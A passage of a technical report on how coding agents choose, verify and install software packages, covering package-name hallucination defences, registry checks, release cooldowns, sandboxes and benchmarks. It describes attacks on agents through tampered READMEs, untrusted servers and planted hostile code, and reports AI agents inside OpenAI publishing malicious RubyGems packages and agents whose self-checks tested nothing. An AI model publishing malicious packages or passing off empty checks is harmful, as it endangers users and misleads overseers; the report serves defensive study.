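*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month between them. They averaged several hundred downloads each, so most were minor packages. GitHub already blocks reuse of the names of some heavily copied repositories, and Bloom excluded those from its count. Bloom's researchers confirmed the attack on a package of their own.

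A release published this way came with a valid attestation that named the attacker's repository. That repository had the same name as the one the maintainer had approved, so an agent would have had to compare the repositories' permanent ID numbers to tell them apart.

Bloom reported the flaw on June 6. GitHub confirmed it three days later but didn't announce its fix until October 2. A new Trusted Publishing set-up now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes with it, and the first successful publication ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub hasn't said whether this also applies to set-ups that had published before the change. Myers doesn't know of anyone exploiting the flaw, but can't rule it out.

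The underlying problem, that someone else can claim an abandoned name, was already known. BoostSecurity credits Tal Skverer with first disclosing it for GitHub's identity tokens in February 2025. In one later attempt to fix it, GitHub joined an organisation's name and number with a hyphen. Somebody could register an organisation whose whole name matched another's combined name and number, so GitHub withdrew the feature and later restored it with a different separator.

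### How much a missing attestation matters

Many good packages have no attestation. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* checked 27 of the most downloaded npm packages in 2026 and found that about half didn't use trusted publishing. The sample is tiny, comes from a company that scores packages, and doesn't cover PyPI, so it is a poor guide to overall adoption.

If half of the good packages in a group lack an attestation, a missing attestation can at most double the odds that a package in that group is bad. The odds double only if every bad package lacks one too.

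Some careful maintainers also avoid automated publishing. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, says publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor login is the most secure route for many projects today. It recommends this for security-critical libraries with a small group of trusted maintainers, partly because automated build systems have more parts that can go wrong.

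A missing attestation may soon become more informative. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) sets a target of January 2027 for ending direct publication with tokens that bypass two-factor login. Projects that use such tokens will have to switch to Trusted Publishing or have a maintainer approve each release. A change in a package's release pattern is already better evidence than a missing attestation alone. If 20 releases in a row had attestations from the same repository and the 21st has none, the release process has changed in some way.

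### Whether AI authorship should lower trust

An agent could treat AI authorship as further evidence of how much to trust a package, but it is hard to tell whether authorship adds anything once the agent knows how people tested, reviewed and used it.

There are good reasons to think that AI authorship should lower an agent's initial trust in a package. The heaviest users of AI get less human review of their code. Models also share mistakes, so an agent that inspects a package written by a similar model may miss the same faults that the author missed. Hillah and colleagues also cite two older studies. In the first, from 2022, about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks had exploitable flaws. In the second, a 2023 study with 47 participants, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and believed it was more secure. The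 models tested in both studies are long out of date.

The best direct comparison doesn't support trusting a package much less because an AI wrote it. Mao and colleagues found that high-risk security alerts were about equally common in matched AI and human code, so AI authorship has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 on that measure. This may not hold for packages that agents publish without supervision.

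How a package was made seems to matter more than whether a model wrote it. Claude wrote most of both vinext and the Rust version of Bun, but vinext's tests missed several critical security flaws, while the regressions that got past Bun's much larger set of tests were mostly minor. Skills written by models also ranged from harmful to better than human-written ones, depending largely on whether the model had tried the procedure first. These comparisons cover only a few projects and experiments, and nobody seems to have tested directly whether authorship or process better predicts faults in published packages.

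Human authorship is little protection against deliberate attacks, because the risk depends on who controlled the release, which authorship doesn't reveal. litellm and Red Hat's packages were established projects with human maintainers, and Udinmwen reports that North Korean hackers have hidden malware in trusted packages with millions of weekly users. AI agents have published malicious packages too. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes hundreds of them to agents inside OpenAI.

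### Marks on AI-written code

Even if authorship were good evidence, agents would often have no reliable way to find out about it. The existing marks all have gaps.

| Mark | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Commits from an agent's own account | It misses nearly all of Claude Code's known commits |
| A co-author line in the commit message | Developers can remove it or add it falsely, and it doesn't show how much the AI wrote |
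| A configuration file for an agent | It shows that someone set up an agent, but not which code the agent wrote |
| A comment in the code | It depends on the developer's honesty |
| A note in the changelog, as in chardet | Few projects are known to do this |
| Software that detects AI writing | It can flag code from before AI tools were common |

Most of these marks are in the repository's history, which an installed package normally doesn't include. An attestation can help an agent find the right history because it identifies the exact source version. However, it records how the package was built, not who or what wrote the code.

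When most AI-written packages are unlabelled, a missing label is nearly useless for judging a package's risk. Suppose half of all packages are AI-written, 4% of those and 2% of the human-written ones have a serious fault, and a fifth of the AI-written ones are labelled. A package chosen at random has a 3% chance of a serious fault. Finding a label raises that to 4%, but finding none lowers it only to 2.9%.

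A penalty for labelled packages would also fall increasingly on honest developers, because anyone can avoid it by deleting one line from a commit message. chardet's maintainer, who is open about using Claude, would be trusted less than someone who used the same model and didn't disclose it.

A label could still help an agent choose how to inspect a package. An agent that knows Claude wrote the code can choose tests based on a published standard, or a reviewer from another company, over a second opinion from Claude. Naming the model is more useful for this than a general "AI-generated" label, and developers have less reason to hide the name if disclosing it doesn't count against them.

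## Checks an agent can make, and what each one catches

An invented package name or a wrong result does no harm until somebody installs the package or relies on the result, so an agent can check for faults at several points before then. The early checks tend to take little effort, but each catches only a narrow range of faults.

### While the model writes the name

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stops a model from writing invented package names in install commands. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. When the model starts a `pip install` line in a block of code, the program compares each possible next token with a list of the 706,618 names on PyPI. It rules out any token that couldn't lead to a listed name, and lets the name end only where a listed name ends. A model that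 would have written `google-protobuf`, which isn't on PyPI, has to write a listed name instead.

Five small models named packages that did not exist between 3.3% and 8.4% of the time without PackMonitor's filter. The filter cut this to zero for all five, but answers took 7% to 28% longer to generate. Earlier researchers had instead retrained two small models on correct package names. For one of them, this cut the rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left scores on that test unchanged, as expected, because the test rarely calls for an install command.

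The zero follows from the design, because the filter and the test used the same list. The models still recommended packages, and Code Llama named more with the filter (1,514) than without it (1,004). Liu and colleagues don't report whether the substitutes suited the task. Once a model has begun a wrong name, it can only finish with a listed name that starts with the same letters, and that name may belong to an unrelated package or one that an attacker registered.

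The filter also covers only install commands in chat answers, not import statements, requirements files or whole agent sessions. It requires control over how the model picks tokens, which customers of a hosted model generally don't have. Instead of all of PyPI, a company could use a list of its own approved packages or a month-old copy of the index, which would leave out every name registered since.

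A developer can also train a model not to invent package names. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called adaptive unlearning. The model answers programming requests and lists the packages it would use, and a program looks up each name in a copy of the PyPI index. Training then makes the existing names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. When a request no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the process repeats.

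This training cut the rate of invented names from 21.2% to 2.6% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 27.8% to 6.1% in a 16-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average coding score rose slightly, but the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The researchers trained the models on only 20 requests, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested them on 40 variants of the same requests. The results therefore show that the effect carries over to new wording, but they don't show whether it carries over to new tasks.

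If somebody registers an invented package name before training starts, the registry lookup marks it as valid and the training makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning. They warn that nothing in the process would reveal it, so they recommend training on an audited index. Churilov found that about 1% of invented names gained a package within six months, which suggests that few names would be affected by chance, but an attacker would pick the names that models invent most often. PackMonitor has a milder form of the problem, because its filter lets a registered name through but doesn't make the model more likely to recommend it.

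Even a trustworthy registry provides only a limited check. In one of the paper's examples, the training replaced the nonexistent packages `wsgi` and `asgi` with `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`, but `wsgiref` is a module that ships with Python and doesn't need to be installed.

### Evidence in the prompt

Other defences don't change the model's training or vocabulary. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven of them on eight small models and four programming languages. One, called retrieval, adds five entries from the package registry to the prompt. In another, the model criticises and revises its own answer up to five times. The other five change only how the model picks tokens, for example by always taking the most probable one.

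With no defence, 29.7% of the packages that the models named did not exist. Retrieval lowered this to 18.1%, the best average result. It helped in Python, Ruby and Rust, but in JavaScript it raised the rate for seven of the eight models, with an average increase of 12.7 percentage points across all eight. The researchers suspect that the problem was their npm index or the way they searched it.

A defence can score well by making the model recommend fewer packages, so the study also measured how well the recommendations fitted each task. Of the methods scored on both measures, always choosing the most probable token gave the best balance.

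When the request itself contained a false package name, the average rate in Python with no defence rose from 22% to 73%. Retrieval brought that down to 38%, while the methods that change only how tokens are picked gave little reliable protection. Those methods add no information about which packages exist, and the model is likely to repeat a name that is already in the prompt. Retrieval adds that information, but the model may not use it.

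### Looking up the name

Before installing a package, an agent can check whether it exists in the registry, for example with `pip index versions`. This takes a moment and catches every invented name that nobody has registered.

The lookup rejects some good names, such as a company's private packages or the import name `cv2`, and accepts any registered name, even if it's the wrong package. This could happen in the PDF job from the start of this report. The library tabula-py extracts tables from PDFs, and code loads it with `import tabula`, but the PyPI package called tabula is a different package. An agent that sees the error "No module named tabula" might look up the name, find it and install the wrong package. The same can happen with camelot-py, another library for PDF tables, which code imports as `camelot`.

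*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) adds a second layer for such cases. If PyPI has no package by that name, the detector checks a list of 24 known differences between import names and install names. If it does, a classifier estimates whether the package is genuine from features of its name and two registry fields. When a package fails, the model tries again, and after that the task goes to a larger model.

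They tested this on 300 requests with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The small model used up its attempts on 0% to 10% of routine coding requests, but on 40% to 73% of requests written to get it to use a false name. After the larger model tried the failed requests, 76% of all requests had code with no flagged package.

The detector flagged 179 names, 90 of which were registered on PyPI. Of those 90 flags, 54 were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are import names of well-known libraries. The detector collects names from import statements, so many of these flags were probably on correct code, such as a line that loads Pillow. Raj and Sahu's conclusion that about half of the models' inventions were already registered, as squats or poor lookalikes, therefore seems too alarming. These import names are still dangerous in an install command,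 so an agent should apply the check there.

The classifier combines 400 decision trees, but it did no better than a single rule that flags a package if PyPI shows neither a maintainer nor a link to GitHub. An attacker can easily add a GitHub link, and Raj and Sahu didn't test the classifier against attackers who had done so. Better metadata signals exist, but they give only probabilistic evidence about whether a package is safe.

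### Searching the web and the documentation

A search can find the package a developer wants, which a lookup can't do. In 2025, TrendAI tested plain models on 100 web-development tasks, then gave three coding agents the ten tasks on which the models had invented the most package names. The agents invented roughly half as many, and Cursor did best, using tool servers for web search and current documentation.

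Some of that improvement is probably an artefact, because tasks picked for having gone badly tend to go better the second time, with or without a search. A model also wrote the tasks, and several required libraries that don't exist, such as GraphitORM and VulcanMind, so the agents were partly following instructions. Searching also caused some errors. For example, Cursor listed `serverless-python-requirements`, a JavaScript package, as a Python dependency.

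Newer evidence on repository addresses is stronger. Spira and colleagues' agents were mostly right when they searched and mostly wrong when they didn't, but they often skipped the search. Searching therefore helps much more if the harness requires it. The agent should also get the install name from the project's own documentation, since another page may repeat a name that a model invented.

### Hooks, approved lists and lockfiles

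Telling an agent to be careful protects it less than running a program that checks for the danger. Bagmar and Saraf tested both against setup instructions they had tampered with. Security prompts helped only with the danger they mentioned. In one comparison, a prompt about versions raised the number of runs that avoided a vulnerable release from 2 to 10 out of 10, but a prompt like that does little about a package from an untrusted server.

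Their alternative is a hook, a small program that runs before every install command and checks the package's name, source and version. It closed most of the gap, but none of the four harnesses they tested came with one. The source is the hardest of these to check, because setup instructions often use `--extra-index-url`, an option that makes pip search a second registry. Bagmar and Saraf found it in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub. Much of this use is legitimate, so blocking the option everywhere would cause constant false alarms. The hook instead needs a list of permitted sources, which somebody has to maintain.

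A company can go further and allow only packages that someone has approved, usually by pointing the installer at a private registry that contains nothing else. This stops every invented, misspelled or squatted name that isn't on the list. Approving packages takes staff time, and developers have to wait whenever they need a new one. Nobody seems to have measured how much approved lists protect agents in practice.

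An approved package can still have a bad release. A lockfile keeps out malicious releases published after the agent creates it, but it doesn't protect against a bad choice the agent made when creating it.

### Waiting before installing a new release

With a waiting period, or cooldown, the installer ignores any release younger than a set age. Attackers who take over a popular package usually have only a short time before someone notices, so even a few days' delay can keep their release out.

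William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). The sample is too small and was not random, so the proportion is imprecise, but recent attacks fit the pattern. *Dependency cooldowns* describes how attackers took over axios, one of the most widely used npm packages, in March 2026 and published malicious versions on both of its release branches within 39 minutes. Those versions were available for a few hours, and the malicious litellm releases that month also lasted only hours. In *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, mcollina argues that waiting a single day after a release is enough to filter out most such attacks.

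Most of the tools that agents use for Python and JavaScript now support a waiting period.

| Tool | Language | Support |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | JavaScript | Since September 2025, and one day by default since version 11 |
| Yarn | JavaScript | Since September 2025 |
| Bun | JavaScript | Since October 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | Since February 2026 |
| uv | Python | Rolling periods since December 2025 |
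| pip | Python | Fixed cut-off dates since January 2026, rolling periods since version 26.1 |
| Poetry | Python | Since version 2.4.0 |
| Bundler | Ruby | Since June 2026 |
| Cargo | Rust | Experimental since August 2026 |
| Go, Composer | Go, PHP | Under discussion |
| Maven, Gradle | Java | No known plans |

Few projects turned on the waiting period when it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects with a configuration for Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, and found that 135 adopted a waiting period in the first ten months. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days, possibly because one security-checking tool flags anything shorter. Warnings from such tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions that were purely about security. Dependabot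 has since made three days its default, which will probably have more effect than advice.

Waiting before installing a new package can still work even if everyone does it, because security companies' scanners install new packages within minutes and have no reason to wait. Apparently only such scanners installed Mythos 5's package before PyPI removed it. Waiting would fail if detection depended on victims noticing the attack, as it may with malware that stays quiet for weeks.

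Checking a package's age doesn't catch a harmful one that has been on the registry for months, including one registered long ago to squat on a name. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, points out that ordinary vulnerabilities also pass, because they are in releases long past any waiting period. The date can also be misleading. In March 2026, attackers who compromised the security scanner Trivy replaced the code behind existing versions instead of publishing a new one. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying commit, so it can treat a version released yesterday as months old.

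Waiting also delays security fixes, and a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation recommends telling coding assistants to prefer the latest stable release. Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a system that enforces this by blocking outdated versions. With Claude Opus 5.5, YUL moved 39 of the 42 runs that would have ended on an old version to the newest release. With DeepSeek, it moved 52 of 54. On the day of the axios attack, such a system would have directed agents to the malicious version.

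An agent can meet both aims by taking the newest release that is at least a week old, with an exception when a newer one fixes a published vulnerability. Dependabot already lets security updates skip the wait. The agent should check for the vulnerability in a database, not in the release notes, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in the notes. Singla and colleagues found that agents update versions more often than humans do, so the rule affects agents more.

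Several tools let the user set the waiting period to zero for a single command. An agent trying to clear an error may find that option, so the setting belongs somewhere the agent can't change it.

### Reading the code and running it in a sandbox

An agent can download a prebuilt Python package and unpack it as an ordinary archive, without installing it or running anything. It can then read the files for signs of trouble, such as code that collects passwords or contacts an unexpected server. This takes a minute or two for a small package but is impractical for a large one with many dependencies. A quick reading also misses code hidden in compiled files and transitive dependencies, which is where the PromptMink attackers put theirs. Scanners such as Datadog's GuardDog are faster, but they find only patterns that somebody has written a rule for. A package's files may also contain text meant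 to mislead an agent that reads them.

A sandbox limits the damage from anything the agent misses in its reading. It is a closed environment, such as a container or a temporary virtual machine, with its own files and restricted access to everything else. TrendAI recommends starting each run from a clean copy, allowing connections only to approved addresses, and logging every install command and network call. TrendAI's report gives no measurements of how much this helps.

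A sandbox's protection depends on what it contains and what it can connect to. If it holds cloud credentials and has an open internet connection, a malicious package can steal the credentials as easily as on a laptop. A program that only reads PDFs and writes spreadsheets needs neither the credentials nor the connection once its packages are installed. The restrictions also have to work. The sandbox Mythos 5 was in had an internet connection by mistake.

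A sandbox does not prevent a package from returning wrong answers, and a sandboxed run can miss malware that activates only on a particular date or machine. So a run with no suspicious behavior is weak evidence that the package is safe to use outside the sandbox.

### Testing what the code does

Running an example from the documentation is an easy first test. It exposes functions that don't exist, renamed parameters and instructions for an older version. But it covers only the case the library's author had in mind. The agent learns more from an input whose answer it already knows, such as a PDF containing a two-page table with a known number of rows.

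A second implementation helps when there's no known answer. The agent extracts the same tables with two libraries and checks every cell where the results differ. This takes more time and adds another dependency, though only inside the sandbox. Agreement means less if the libraries share code. pdfplumber and camelot-py both rely on the same lower-level PDF reader, pdfminer.six, so a mistake in it could affect both. tabula-py is a better comparison because it uses a separate Java program. Even separately written programs can fail on the same difficult inputs, as the repeated missile-interceptor experiment showed.

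The documents sometimes contain a better check. If a report prints a total at the bottom of a column, the agent can add up the extracted numbers and compare the result with that total. This reveals a missing row without a second library, unless the row contained only zeros.

### Why a second opinion from the same model adds little

Asking the model that wrote the code to review it, or to write tests for it, is a weaker check than it seems. The model tends to miss the same errors again, and a test based on faulty code may pass only if the fault is present.

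In the comparison of seven defences, letting a model criticise and revise its own package list up to five times lowered the average rate of nonexistent packages from 29.7% to 25.6%. Always taking the most probable token, with no review, gave the same rate. Self-review helped more when the false name came from the request. In Python it cut the rate by about a quarter, compared with a seventh on ordinary requests. This is consistent with models being better at catching other people's inventions than their own, although they also had many more errors to catch in that case.

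When the small Llama model failed in Raj and Sahu's study, a larger Llama model took over and failed again in 71 of 85 cases. They recommend using a model from a different family instead, but they didn't test one. The 85 cases were also the hardest requests in the set. If the detector was also rejecting correct imports, it would have counted a better model's correct code as a failure.

A review by the same model takes little compute and can still be worth doing, particularly if the model has something new to work from, such as the library's documentation, an error message or the original PDF. However, the review shouldn't count as an independent check.

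### What a proof checker does differently

In mathematics, computer checking now makes it almost irrelevant who wrote a proof. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

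Those agents wrote the proof in a formal language, and a comparatively small program checked that every step follows from earlier ones. The program rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the agents or read most of what they wrote.

People still need to read the definitions, the assumptions and the final statement, though these are far shorter than 15,000 pages. If the definition of a simple group accidentally left some groups out, the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

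A registry lookup is also mechanical, but anyone can make a package name pass by registering it. Spracklen and colleagues mention the proof language Lean as another area where their training method could use an automatic checker. That checker would be much harder for an attacker to poison.

Programmers can also prove that a program is correct if they can state exactly what it should do. That's fairly easy for a function that sorts a list but very hard for one that extracts tables from PDFs, because a PDF usually records where characters sit on the page, not which of them form a table. Even if one function is proven correct, another part of the package could still steal passwords.

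### A policy for the PDF job

In the PDF job from the beginning of this report, the agent can't make every check for every package, and it doesn't need to.

A check is worth making if the harm it prevents on average exceeds its cost. Suppose one in 10,000 packages is malicious, a check catches half of those, and cleaning up a compromised laptop costs $20,000. The check then saves an average of $1 per package, and an automatic lookup costs far less than that. A check that takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, perhaps $15, would be worth making only if the possible harm were above $300,000. These numbers are illustrative, but because automatic checks cost so much less than people's time, they should cover everything, while people should check only a few cases.

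The developer therefore sets up the automatic part once, where the agent can't edit it. pip accepts only prebuilt files from PyPI that are at least seven days old, and a hook checks the name, source and version before each install. The program runs in a container that can read the PDFs and write to one output folder, but has no credentials and no network connection after installation.

The agent then decides which packages it needs. It had planned to save the tables with pandas, which would install six packages. If the user is happy with CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can open, the agent should instead write its own function with Python's standard library, in about ten lines. The function's correct behaviour is easy to state, and a few tests cover most of it. The agent still has to watch for problems such as cells that begin with an equals sign, which a spreadsheet program may treat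 as formulas. This matters if strangers wrote the reports.

To read the PDFs, though, the agent should use pdfplumber instead of writing its own parser. The format is large and full of special cases, and a parser written in an afternoon would probably have more silent faults than one people have used for years. The same is true of code for encryption and for sanitizing HTML that users submit. The agent takes the install name from the project's own documentation, checks the full list of packages that would come with it, and records them in a lockfile.

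Before processing the whole folder, the agent tries a handful of real reports, including one with a table that crosses a page break and one that is only a scanned image. It compares the number of extracted rows with the number on the page, and the sums with any printed totals. How much more it should check depends on what the spreadsheets are for.

| Use of the spreadsheets | Worst likely harm | Further checks | When to involve a person |
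|---|---|---|---|
| One-off look at public reports | A wrong table that costs somebody an hour | None | If a check fails |
| Weekly job on confidential reports | A leaked document, or errors that build up for months | tabula-py on a sample each month, and an alert when totals don't match | Before adding a package or allowing network access |
| Figures for payments or published accounts | A large financial loss | Both libraries on every report | Before any change of package or version, and for every figure on which the libraries disagree |

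Whatever the spreadsheets are for, the agent should stop and ask a person if it is told to install from an unfamiliar server, if the only suitable package is new and has no known maintainer, or if the job seems to need a release that is still in its waiting period. It should also ask if a library would send the PDFs to an outside service, since only the owner of the documents can decide whether that is acceptable.

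When an agent asks a person about a package, the question should be specific enough to answer. "May I install tabula?" makes it easy to say yes without checking. A more useful message would ask to install tabula-py, explaining that the library's README gives that name and that the PyPI package called tabula is unrelated. A person can answer that in a few seconds, and is more likely to read the next question if the agent doesn't ask about every package.

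## Testing whether agents check what they use

A finished program doesn't show whether the agent checked the packages it used, so this has to be tested directly. A test can measure whether the model invents package names, whether the agent installs packages it should have rejected, or whether it notices false documentation and faulty libraries. Good results on one of these don't carry over to the others. In a control experiment, Bagmar and Saraf gave agents a project that uses the Python library Celery but doesn't specify which package to install. All seven models found the right name in every run, yet most of the same agents installed a package from an untrusted server when a README included instructions to do so.

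Spracklen et al. and Churilov have thoroughly measured how often models invent package names, at least when a model gives a single answer without using tools. There is less evidence on agents installing bad packages, and hardly any on agents using faulty libraries.

### Packages an agent should reject

Bagmar and Saraf wrote twelve test scenarios, each a small Python project with a trap in its files. Every agent got the same request to set up the project, with no mention of security. Afterwards, a command listed what the agent had installed, along with the versions and sources.

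An agent that installed a bad package and then warned about it still failed, because the package could already have run its code. These late warnings made up 68 of the 91 failures in the main test of misleading names.

The table shows how often each agent avoided or flagged the trap before installing anything. A "similar name" is a plausible variant of a real package's name, such as azurecore for azure-core.

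| Harness and model | Similar name | Untrusted server, same machine | Untrusted server, internet | Server hidden in requirements file | Vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 3/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30/30 | 1/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 0/30 |
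| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25/30 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 29/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 29/30 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 6/10 | 0/30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 | 0/30 |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 2/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |

Detection rates depend heavily on the harness. Opus 4.8 caught the server running on the same machine every time in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs when Bagmar and Saraf repeated the test in Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 caught the internet server more often in Copilot CLI than in Claude Code. Each result therefore applies to a model in a particular harness, not to the model alone. Small differences in the table mean little, since 6 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

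No agent refused to install a version with a published vulnerability, but Opus 4.8 in Claude Code named the flaw after installing the version in 28 of 30 runs. This warning is more useful than a late warning about malware, because the developer can usually change the version before the program goes into use.

The experiment provides much less evidence about excessive caution. The agents raised no false alarms on a few harmless projects, but those didn't include hard cases such as a company's legitimate private server or a sound package that is only a week old. *CodeIPI*, which hides hostile instructions in coding tasks, has a similar limitation. It runs 35 tampered and 10 harmless samples in a container with no network, and no model raised a false alarm. But an agent that wrongly objects to a quarter of harmless projects would still have about a 6% chance of raising no objection to any of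 the ten.

Other tests plant code instead of instructions. *LivePI* (2026) includes a plausible developer toolkit whose utility files run hostile code as soon as a program imports them. One version searches a fake user's files for cryptocurrency wallets and emails a report to the testers.

An agent can also choose badly among packages that are all harmless. Singla and colleagues propose DepDec-Bench, a benchmark with four kinds of task. In one, the project already has a suitable package, so an agent asked to fix date parsing fails if it adds another. In the other three, a new package is justified, the standard library is enough, or the agent has to change a package's version without picking a vulnerable one. The benchmark would run each task once with the project's dependency policy in the prompt and once without it, to separate how well an agent follows the policy from how well it judges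 on its own.

The proposal, from January 2026, has no model results, and nobody seems to have published results by model for a benchmark of this kind since. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that the packages agents add are mostly for testing and development. Records of real projects can't replace such a benchmark, because a pull request rarely shows which alternatives the agent considered.

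### False instructions and faulty tools

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose context file specifies one convention while all the code uses another, such as `print` instead of logging. They then had agents add a feature. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 followed the file in 86.4% of its choices, and Codex with GPT-6 Sol did so in 93.9%.

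Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway, while Codex mentioned it in 2 of 80. Codex also rewrote working code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions saying that existing code takes precedence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

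That sentence isn't a general solution, because the file was out of date in all 40 projects and an agent that always trusts the code would score perfectly. The same agent would fail in *Precedent or Intent?*, where the written rule was right and the old code was wrong. A fair test needs both cases, with some evidence in the project, such as dates or commit messages, that lets the agent tell them apart.

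An agent can also be misled and still finish the job. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) compared three outdated instructions from real projects with corrected versions and with no instruction, over 732 runs. One outdated instruction was a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but many agents passed its output through another program, which made the call look successful. In 19 of 40 runs with Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its own repair tested nothing.

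The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so measuring only task success would have missed the problem. Sonnet 5.5 wasted effort when the command was outdated, making roughly a third more tool calls, or about two more per run. No agent corrected the file, so the next agent to use it would find the same outdated command.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested faulty tools by altering one tool result in simulated jobs such as booking travel or trading shares. Six older models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values.

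Across all the faults, the versions of each model that reason before answering noticed fewer problems:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.2% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 82.5% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3 | 84.0% | 67.5% |

Only the Qwen difference is clear. Telling the two Claude versions to check every result made no measurable difference.

These experiments cover context files and simulated tools. No published test seems to measure whether agents notice that a package's documentation contradicts its code, or whether they wrongly reject sound new packages.

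### A closed registry with planted packages

One experiment could fill both gaps. Researchers would copy part of PyPI as it stood on a fixed date, including release dates, maintainers and source links, and serve the copy inside a closed network. They would also provide a search tool and copies of the projects' documentation, because some of the checks under test require searching. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) shows that such a setup is practical. Its agents searched and browsed a local imitation of the web with 56 working services, and no traffic left the network.

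The tasks contain four kinds of planted material, and each task also runs without the plant.

| Kind | With the plant | Without the plant | Right response to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | The README names a package that a model once invented, and the registry has a hostile package under that name | The README names the real package | Find and use the real package |
| Wrong package | The setup notes say `tabula` | The setup notes say `tabula-py` | Install `tabula-py` |
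| New package | The only suitable package is two weeks old, sound and from a known maintainer | An older package does the same job | Check the new package and use it |
| False documentation | The documentation promises every row of a table, but the code drops the last row of each page | The documentation mentions the missing rows | Recover the rows and report the fault |

The README supplies the invented name because waiting for the model to invent one would take too long. At Churilov's rates, only about one package mention in 25 would be usable, and each agent would face different names. The registry's log of failed requests can still record any names the agents invent themselves.

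The hostile package tries to send fake passwords to a dummy server inside the network. It can't do any harm, but its code has to look harmful, because an agent that read the code of a package that did nothing would be right to accept it. In Bagmar and Saraf's runs, Opus 4.8 sometimes unpacked a package without installing it, found code that collected secrets, and refused to go on.

Every run starts from a fresh container with an ordinary request that doesn't mention security. A scripted user answers the agent's questions without revealing what was planted. As in SkillsBench, the comparison is between runs of the same task by the same agent, so the task's difficulty affects both. Each version needs several runs because an agent's results vary a lot even when nothing is wrong. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the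 time.

### What to measure

- Planted-install rate is the share of runs with a bad package in which the agent installs it, even if it later removes it or warns the user. For false documentation, where installing the package isn't the mistake, the equivalent is the share of runs that deliver a table with missing rows.
- Wrongful refusal is the share of runs with a good package, old or new, in which the agent rejects it or gives up.
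- Task success is the share of runs whose output passes tests that the agent can't see.
- Cost covers tokens, time and the number of questions to the user.
- Reported doubt is the share of runs in which the agent tells the user about the problem, with warnings before and after installation counted separately.

Tests need to measure an agent's stated doubts separately from its actions, because an agent can report a problem and carry on anyway, as Claude Code did in Xu and Wu's projects. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tests agents on tampered repositories and measures both. A dummy server records whether data left the container, and a language model reads the transcript to check whether the agent warned anyone.

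An agent that refuses every package gets a perfect planted-install rate of zero but is useless. One solution is to score the invented-name and wrong-package tasks in pairs. The agent gets credit only if it finishes the version without the plant using the good package and also finishes the version with the plant while avoiding the bad one. An agent that refuses every package or installs every package then scores zero. One that accepts packages at random with probability p passes at most p(1 − p) of the pairs, which never exceeds 25%.

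Evaluators should still publish the separate measures, since users weigh the errors differently. A hobbyist might lose ten minutes to a wrongful refusal, while a bank may accept many such refusals to avoid one malicious package.

### The same package under three labels

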